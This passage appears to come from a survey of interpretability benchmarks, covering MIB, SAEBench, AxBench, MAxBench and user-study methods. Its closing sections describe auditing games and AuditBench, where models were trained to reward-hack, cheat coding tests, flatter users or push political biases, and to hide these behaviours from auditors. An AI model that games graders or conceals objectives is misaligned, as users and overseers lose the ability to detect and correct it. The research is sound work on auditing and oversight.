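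Some disagreement between the two measures is expected, because one uses all the output probabilities and the other uses only the chosen answer. A tiny change in the probabilities can flip an answer that was nearly a tie. Many of the reversals were also minor. Geng and colleagues compared circuits made by small and large edits to the published indirect-object circuit. When the two measures ranked a pair of circuits differently, the circuit with the better probability-based score matched the model's answers 2.75 percentage points less often, on average.

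The choice of replacement signals made a much larger difference. In one task, a model completes a sentence about an event with an end year later than the start year. With signals from other prompts, the scores favoured the worse of two edited circuits in 4.4% of pairs. When Geng and colleagues set the signals to zero instead, this rose to 53.4%, and the favoured circuits were worse by about 26 points. The difference was larger for a network from InterpBench, where the scores favoured an edited version over the known circuit in 1.1% of comparisons with signals from other prompts and 71.7% with zeros.

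Geng and colleagues argue that removing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the parts that remain. A circuit can then score well because it works on these unusual inputs, even if it poorly describes what the model normally does. To test this, they restored some of the model's original signals in 100 cases where the wrong preference had persisted, and the preference reversed in 96 of them. This is good evidence that distorted inputs contribute to the problem, but 96% is not an estimate of how often they are to blame, because the researchers selected both the cases and the signals.

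MIB doesn't replace signals with zeros, so the worst of these results don't apply to it. The milder results probably do apply, because Geng and colleagues also found reversals when they scored circuits by the difference between two answers, as MIB does. Their own check has a similar weakness, because it also measures a circuit's answers while the signals outside the circuit are replaced.

A circuit can also score well without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number of parts in either. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

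Li and Subramani then tested circuits by removing them from the model. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. The circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks that the model seems to need for everything. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, but they varied widely between examples. The neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

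MIB does not test for specificity. A method that always returned the model's general-purpose parts would not get a perfect score, but CPR and CMD would not penalise it for returning them. Running each circuit on the other tasks would test for this with little extra work, because MIB already has several tasks for most of its models.

### Scoring a variable

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Each task comes with a simple algorithm. For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries 1 if the sum is 10 or more, then adds the tens digits and the carry.

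An interchange intervention tests whether a language model works in the same way as a proposed algorithm. For 17 + 25, the ones add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a researcher runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, the tens add up to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer is 32. The researcher then runs the language model on 17 + 25, replaces the activations that the method identified as storing the carry with those from the model's run on 30 + 47, and checks whether the model answers 32. The method's score is the percentage of such swaps that give the expected answer.

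It is important to replace the carry and nothing else. If the researcher copied all the activations from a late layer, the model would probably answer 77, the sum of 30 and 47. The carry may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron stores the carry plus some other quantity z, and a second neuron stores the carry minus z:

| Run | Carry | z | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
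| 17 + 25 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 30 + 47 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 17 + 25 with the other carry | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Swapping either neuron would change z as well. The solution is to swap the average of the two neurons, which equals the carry, and keep their difference fixed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the coordinates of the activations, swaps the values along a few of the new axes, and trains the rotation so that the swaps give the expected answers as often as possible.

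The other methods choose from units that already exist. One learns a mask that selects individual neurons. Another does the same with the features of publicly available SAEs. As a baseline, MIB includes a swap of the full set of activations at one position in the text. Average scores across layers, as Arad and colleagues report them, were:

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 | Country of a city, Llama 3.1 |
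|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 31% | 54% | 58% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 33% | 47% | 53% |
| Selected SAE features | 51% | 32% | 38% | 50% |
| All activations | 44% | 29% | 35% | 47% |

In the multiple-choice task, "answer position" means whether the right option is first, second, third or fourth. The first version of the MIB paper gave slightly different figures for it (79% for DAS, 56% for selected neurons and 48% for SAE features), but the methods ranked in the same order.

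MIB separates the position from the letter by using partner questions whose options have a different order and different letters. Suppose the partner's right answer is its second option, Q. Swapping in the partner's position should make the model answer B, the letter of the original question's second option, while swapping in the partner's letter should make it answer Q. DAS separated the two in many layers, which is decent evidence that the models first work out where the answer is and then look up its letter.

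DAS has an advantage over the SAEs because it builds its directions for the variable in question, whereas the SAEs were trained without any particular variable in mind. Comparing the SAEs with selected neurons is fairer, because both methods choose from ready-made units with the same kind of mask. The SAE features were usually no better than the neurons they were meant to improve on. Mueller and colleagues add that the SAE results ranged from nearly the best to nearly the worst.

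The scores for the carry are weak. Half of MIB's pairs of sums are random, and in about half of those the two carries are the same, so the answer shouldn't change. In the other half of the pairs, the answer should always change. An intervention that did nothing would therefore be right about 25% of the time. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 scores as no better than chance, and they see only faint signs of success even in Llama 3.1.

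They suggest that these models may not have a carry variable, or may store it non-linearly, where DAS can't find it. A low score on this benchmark could mean either that the method is poor or that the hypothesis about the model is wrong, because nobody knows how the models add. A low score on InterpBench is easier to interpret, since the circuit is certainly there.

RAVEL also has a high baseline. A method should be able to change the continent that a model associates with Paris without changing its country or language. Half of the questions are about the attribute that the researcher swapped, and the other half are about a different attribute, where the answer should stay the same. A method that changes nothing would therefore score about 50%, so DAS's 58% for the country is only about 8 points above the baseline.

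### Gains from non-linear mappings

The only team to enter the variables track of the 2025 contest added non-linear functions to the rotation in DAS. One version used a simple function that squashes large values, and the other also used a small neural network during training. In Llama 3.1, the simpler version raised the score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, its country from 58% to 70%, and its language from 63% to 72%. The version with the neural network scored about the same on these and raised the score for the answer's position from 77% to 81%. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53%, one point below DAS, and the team did not enter the other version.

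These would be the largest gains of the contest if they reflect how the model works. But Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted mapping can match nearly any algorithm to a network, and Arad and colleagues cite that proof as a warning about these results. Mueller and colleagues wrote that beating the baselines on the carry would take real progress, but in principle a flexible enough mapping could beat them even if the model had no carry variable.

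The simpler version did as well as the more flexible one on RAVEL. This is reassuring, since extra flexibility would probably help if the mapping, rather than the model, were producing the score. But the evidence is only indirect, and MIB doesn't include the obvious control of training the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights. Unfamiliar test data would also help check this, as it did when Sutter and colleagues changed the names in their sentences. MIB's private test set has new names for the indirect-object task, but the team did not enter that task.

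Until MIB has such a control, methods can score higher on its causal variable track by using more flexible mappings, with no penalty for the added flexibility. A leaderboard could list linear and non-linear mappings separately, or report how far each method's score exceeds its score on a random network. Either approach would still include non-linear methods, in case models store some variables non-linearly.

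### What came after the 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP's 2026 challenge instead invited researchers to recheck published interpretability results with stronger baselines (including random and trivial ones), other models and datasets, and tests of which components of a method produce its gains. It explicitly welcomed negative results. Such checks could address some of MIB's gaps. Every MIB score is for a model of at most 8 billion parameters on a task whose answer is a name, a number, a letter or a fact about a city, so a method's rank may not carry over to a larger model writing a long argument or a computer program.

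*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks test only whether a method finds the right parts of a circuit, and leave people to explain those parts. It introduces a benchmark for explanations that AI agents write about a circuit's parts and how they work together. The benchmark uses networks from InterpBench, where researchers know what each part is supposed to do because they assigned its role before training.

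## How do benchmarks score methods that extract concepts from a model?

Benchmarks for circuits and variables start from a task or variable that researchers chose, such as picking the right name or carrying a digit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead returns a dictionary of unnamed features, often tens of thousands, and someone has to work out what each one stands for and whether these are the units the model uses. There are no known correct answers to check against, because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

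### Why the training targets don't settle the question

An SAE can meet both of its training targets, accurate reconstruction and few active features, and still return the wrong units, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Two dictionaries could rebuild its activations perfectly:

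| Dictionary | Size | Active for a blue square | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per colour and per shape | 6 | "blue" and "square" | 2λ |
| One feature per combination | 9 | "blue square" | λ |

Here the penalty is λ for each active feature. Training favours the second dictionary, although the first contains the network's own units. At the extreme, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own feature. It would have no error and only one active feature at a time but explain nothing.

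Sparsity also causes a problem called feature absorption, which occurs when one concept implies another. Every zebra is striped, so having both "zebra" and "striped" active for a zebra is redundant. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by learning "zebra" and "striped, except for zebras". A researcher who labelled the second feature "striped" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent zebras as striped.

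### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, call good reconstruction and sparsity necessary but not sufficient. Their benchmark has eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when it runs on the rebuilt activations? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it? |
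| Sparse probing | Can one or a few features detect a known concept, such as a profession or a language? |
| Feature absorption | Does the main feature for a concept miss cases that other features cover? |
| RAVEL | Can an intervention change the country a model associates with Paris but not the language? |
| Unlearning | Can an intervention remove dangerous biology knowledge and leave other knowledge intact? |
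| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does removing a few features make a biased classifier less biased? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing one concept's features damage only the probe for that concept? |

Loss recovered compares the model's prediction error when it runs normally (H), when it uses the rebuilt activations (H*), and when zeros replace the activations (H₀).

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

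If these errors were 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE would recover 7.6/8, or 95%, of the lost performance.

SCR starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, so the probe learns gender along with profession. Researchers then remove the few features most associated with gender. If those features contain all the information about gender and little else, the probe should get better at recognising the profession.

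Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict better results on the other measures. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries. It reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly less accurately than the best designs, but at the usual levels of sparsity it came first on five of the eight measures.

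The best dictionary size also depended on the measure. Increasing it from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to describe. But it also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. It lowered SCR scores for most other designs. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in the smaller model, Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary. They also warn that the measures based on known concepts cover only a small fraction of each SAE's features.

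### How reliable are the measures?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored. Chanin created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and added a perfect SAE whose features were the true ones. The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. At TPP's standard setting, scores barely correlated with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, when the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

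The other measures were often too noisy to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three runs of each. For nine combinations of measure and setting, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The measures' rankings correlated moderately for SAEs of very different designs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all for the similar ones (0.08). A small improvement in one run could therefore easily be luck. The most reliable alternative was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even that did not reliably separate variants of one design.

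SAEBench's main finding probably still holds after the audit. Matryoshka SAEs did well on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing as well as on SCR and TPP, the two measures the audit discredited. Reconstruction error distinguished the SAEs more consistently than any other measure, but it is a poor predictor of how they score on the others.

A score can also be consistent without measuring what it is meant to measure. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automated interpretability and causal editing. This fits the earlier finding that descriptions of SAE features often score as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

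### AxBench

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways to detect a concept in text and to steer a model towards it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept, and about 72 test examples. They made some test examples deliberately hard by using a related word in another sense. For example, if the concept were river banks, the passage might be about a bank that lends money.

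The simplest competitor is the difference of means:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far an activation points in the direction w. They steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it generates text.

The detection score is AUROC, as in InterpBench, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions, and another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

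score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a model that just repeats "bridge, bridge, bridge" gets nothing for including bridges. Average scores over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light retraining of the model) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
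| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the concept is present. For steering, it means asking the model to include the concept.

The two SAE rows show that much of the failure at detection came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries usually contained a feature that responded to the concept. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier warning that a probe can pick up information the model doesn't use.

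The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, which in their original form had no labelled examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result. But they took the concepts from the SAEs' own descriptions, so the SAE supposedly had a feature for every concept.

### Did the replies rescue SAEs?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features for steering. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes, and few do both strongly. One feature responded to the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school". Another promoted words for hair, and turning it up produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

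To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues turned each one up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They checked whether the words associated with the feature became more likely, and dropped features with little effect. Their results for Gemma-2-9B, next to the scores from AxBench, were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs in the new set-up, without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
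| SAEs in the new set-up, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering accounts for only part of the large gain over AxBench, about a quarter of it at layer 31. But filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. The result is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user picks.

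In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts, and looked for features active mainly on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". With the best matches from each forum, steering came close to LoRA's score from AxBench and about equaled it on several forums, but prompting still scored higher.

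These concepts were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the intervention strength separately for each feature, and say that AxBench used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for every concept, so this may not explain the difference. Better labels are the more likely explanation, because the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the grade for including the concept, the only grade that depends on the label.

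More recent work tries to predict which features will steer well. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the arrangement of an SAE's features, which researchers can calculate from its weights alone, partly predicts how strongly they have to change a feature to get a fixed effect. The prediction weakened in deep layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. It suggests adding related features, because an SAE may have split one concept into several features.

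### Is there one correct set of features?

If SAEs split concepts differently, the choice of dictionary matters. Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken into smaller ones.

They trained SAEs of eight sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, which they call stitching. The reconstruction should improve if a feature supplies information that the smaller SAE lacks, and get worse if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the stitched SAE then counts it twice.

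Leask and colleagues called a feature in the larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Novel features usually improved the reconstruction. Between the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features (43%) were novel. Lin and Liu summarise the stitching results as showing that about a third of the larger SAE's features are absent from the smaller one. One novel feature was for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstruction was considerably worse where that phrase occurred.

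Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but features in larger ones can sometimes be split further. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 features, on the directions of 49,152 features from a large SAE. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. As with the blue square, the large SAE had apparently combined simpler features so that fewer would be active at once.

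As a check, a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the large SAE's features were not simply combinations of these parts.

These results undermine claims that an SAE has found *the* features of a model. Even SAEs with dictionaries of the same size may find different features. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained identically except for the random seed shared only about 30% of their features. Lin and Liu argue that papers crediting a behaviour to one SAE feature therefore rest on an unstated assumption that the feature is one of the model's own units.

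A canonical set could still exist, but finding it would require another method. Leask and colleagues are uncertain about this, and they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for steering, where the result shows whether the choice was good. It helps less in finding out what the model represents, because the answer changes with the dictionary size.

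### MAxBench

In AxBench, each concept gets a single direction. This may be enough for a concept that is either present or absent, but "animal" covers dogs, sparrows and lizards. A method could steer a model to write about dogs every time and get full marks for "animal". In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for concepts with many values and used it to compare ten methods on four language models. The concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years.

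The methods represent a concept in different shapes. Some use a line through the origin. Others use an affine subspace, which is a centre b plus any combination of a few directions:

{b + q₁d₁ + … + qₖdₖ}

The centre is the concept's average activation, and the directions d might lead from there towards birds or reptiles. For days of the week and years, one method draws a curve through the average activation for each value. The curve for days is a loop, with Sunday next to Monday.

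To compare shapes fairly, Appapogu and colleagues pick random points from each one. They move the model's activation h part of the way towards a point s, giving (1 − α)h + αs, and have the model answer an ordinary instruction. A language model grades the answers as in AxBench and lists the animals or other examples in them. A diversity score from 0 to 2 then measures how evenly the answers are spread over individual examples and over categories such as mammals and birds. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four grades. If every answer were fluent, relevant and about dogs, the AxBench score would be 2 but the MAxBench score would be 0.

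Average results for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, included:

| Method | AxBench score | Diversity | MAxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of means between values, with a centre | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Random directions around the same centre | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| SAE features | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Difference of means, single direction | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
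| ReFT-r1 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 0.68 |

All five methods that used an affine subspace scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Most of their advantage came from the subspace's centre. Scores fell when Appapogu and colleagues moved the centre to the origin, and in this model random directions around the right centre scored higher than carefully chosen directions around the origin. Random directions did much worse in the other three models, so the choice of directions also matters in those models.

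Appapogu and colleagues did not centre the SAE features, although centring helped every method they tried it on. The SAEs' low score could therefore reflect this choice as much as the features themselves. An obvious control would be to test the same SAE features centred on the concept's average.

Prompting scored badly in Gemma-3-1B but very well in the larger models. For days of the week, it scored 1.80 to 1.87 in the three larger models, against 0.54 to 1.40 for SAE features. Of those three, the curve through all seven days beat prompting only in Gemma-3-27B, with 1.93 against 1.87. The benchmark tests each model at only one layer and uses five test instructions, so small differences between methods shouldn't count for much.

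### Where the benchmarks agree

AxBench and MAxBench both find that prompting is hard to beat for steering a capable model. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that prompting is a demanding baseline because developers trained these models to follow prompts. Their point matters mainly to someone who wants to understand activations, not just control a model.

The benchmark results also mostly show that SAEs are not the best choice when the concept is known and labelled examples are available. Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, and in MIB, SAE features were usually no better than individual neurons. Chanin cites two further studies with similar results for probes. One was a Google DeepMind study on a safety-related task, after which the company gave SAE research a lower priority. The replies to AxBench narrow the gap considerably, but only for selected features.

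The order of the other methods is much less stable. In AxBench, difference of means came first for detection but was far behind ReFT-r1 for steering. In MAxBench's results for Gemma-3-1B, ReFT-r1 came last. It was also behind on the original AxBench score, so diversity can't explain the reversal. The two benchmarks used different models, concepts and interventions. AxBench adds a direction to the activation, while MAxBench moves the activation towards a chosen point. Appapogu and colleagues avoided adding directions because it often made the model repeat a few examples. A steering method's rank therefore depends partly on how well it suits the benchmark's intervention.

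An SAE can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, such as the anglers' fingers that helped some image models recognise fish. This may be the best reason to use an SAE, but neither AxBench nor MAxBench tests it. Both start from a list of named concepts, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge the supervised methods need. To test this ability, researchers could train a model with a hidden quirk and see whether people find it sooner with an SAE than without one.

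## Do explanations help people complete real tasks?

The benchmarks for circuits and concepts don't measure whether anyone benefits from the results. An SAE feature could steer a model perfectly and still be no help to a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued in 2017 that the test should match the claim, and distinguished three kinds of evaluation:

| Kind | Who takes part | Example | Main drawback |
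|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations | Experts' time is expensive, and the study is hard to design well |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simpler task | Volunteers see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output | The simpler task may leave out something important |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program measures how sparse an explanation is | The score may have little to do with usefulness |

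An application-grounded study measures the outcome the explanation is supposed to improve. For example, researchers who built a system that gives homework hints would check whether students did better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline to show how much a good explanation can help with the task.

Human-grounded studies are cheaper and can have many more participants. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will do, or work out how to change an input to get a different answer from the model. Choosing the better explanation mostly measures plausibility. Predicting the model's output is a more demanding test only if it includes cases where the model is wrong.

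Functionally grounded tests, such as deletion tests for heat maps, MIB's circuit scores and SAEBench, don't require human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such tests most appropriate after experiments with people had shown that the score was a reasonable proxy for a good explanation. They also accepted them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Only about one in ten papers includes a user study.

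### Does a high score predict a useful explanation?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that faithfulness is usually necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to help anyone. They want researchers to complement automatic scores by testing explanations on specific tasks, such as debugging or auditing a model, through methods ranging from interviews to controlled experiments. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 12 had used quantitative metrics to evaluate their explanations and only four had run a user study.

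A study that includes both kinds of measurement can show whether a score is a good proxy for a particular task. Suppose radiologists review 20 scans that a model has misread, and different groups see heat maps from different methods. The results might be:

| Heat map | Deletion score (higher is better) | Errors the radiologists caught |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 11 of 20 |
| Method B | 0.8 | 15 of 20 |
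| Method C | 0.6 | 14 of 20 |
| Method D | 0.4 | 9 of 20 |
| None | – | 12 of 20 |

In this hypothetical example, the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.4. Method A has the best deletion score, but radiologists who used it caught fewer errors than those who saw no heat map. A researcher with only the deletion scores would have recommended the wrong method. Even a perfect correlation across four methods would be weak evidence, so a real validation would need more methods and many more scans.

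Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table for the whole field, with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance in each cell. Patterns in the table could show which tasks need similar explanations. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media both require a quick decision about one case, whereas a scientist looking for general patterns in a dataset may have days. A proxy that works for the first two tasks might not work for the third. Filling in the table would be expensive because every cell requires a study in a real application.

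*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lage and colleagues that compared two proxies for how well people do a task. The cognitive complexity of an explanation predicted performance better than the size of the model did, although counting a model's rules or parameters is easier than measuring cognitive complexity.

### Better decisions or more trust?

An explanation can make people more confident in a model without improving their decisions. In 2022 Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues tested for this with HIVE, a set of experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. They studied one heat-map method and three kinds of image model designed to explain their own predictions. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for several possible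 answers and had to pick the correct answer.

The explanations led people to trust the models even when the predictions were wrong, and they weren't distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. If the researchers had measured only trust, the explanations would have looked successful. The participants were not experts using a model in their own work, so the results may not apply to experts such as radiologists, who can check an explanation against what they know.

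Kathirgamanathan and colleagues asked three specialists to try XALIGN, an interface that displays a model's decision rules next to the scores of three feature attribution methods so users can see where the explanations conflict. The specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in the predictions, but the one with no background in explainability had trouble relating the rules to the scores.

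These are opinions from three people, with no comparison group, so they can't show that the interface improves decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. A stronger study of XALIGN would have some experts use one attribution method and others use the full interface, then compare how often each group accepted wrong predictions.

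### Auditing games

Studies of decisions are easier to score when researchers know in advance what the participants should find. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The game resembles a safety auditor's work, and the known flaw gives researchers a ground truth for scoring.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic grader that rates answers during training. For example, the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did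 not.

The game showed that people can uncover a hidden objective, but not how much interpretability helped. The successful teams could both look inside the model and search its training data, and a comparison of four teams can't separate the effects of the two. Outside auditors would often have no access to the model's internals or its training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out two other limits of games with human players. Skilled auditors are scarce, and they can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead, as Bricken and colleagues had already tried on Marks's model. An AI investigator can start afresh each time, so researchers can run the same audit many times with different tools.

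### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training taught the models to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of these methods.

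The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. In each experiment it gets one additional tool. Some of the tools work without access to the model's internals:

- Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with words that the investigator chose.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion has the model continue a piece of ordinary text, with no chat format.
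- Petri, another auditing agent, supplies summaries of conversations in which it tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Other tools use the model's activations, including SAEs, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. At the end, the investigator makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool. Overall success rates included:

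| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Without it, the three tools were no better than chat alone. Part of the helper's advantage may come from the extra work it does, because the investigator's budget covered only the text the investigator wrote, not what its tools returned. A fairer comparison would limit the number of prompts sent to the audited model.

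Interpretability tools helped in some cases. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessions, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to regulation and to criticism of government. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16, and prefilling with a helper, which uses no activations, succeeded in 15.

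These gains did not carry over to harder targets. On models with the stronger training against confessions, the tools that use activations lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. Testing only the easiest models would have made interpretability tools look much better than they are.

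### Why good tools failed to help

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools with a quicker test of whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often didn't help the investigator. Moshkovitz and colleagues worry about this same problem, where a proxy doesn't predict usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues call it the tool-to-agent gap and traced it to three causes.

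The investigator often left a good tool unused or used it badly. In two thirds of the audits where it had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool. When it had prefilling, it often made the model start with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

Some tools also distracted the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering models towards honesty was more distracting because it made them confess to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then followed up.

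Finally, the investigator could have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the cheating. But the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles and never checked for cheating. The investigator also misread evidence that didn't come from SAEs. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continued, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

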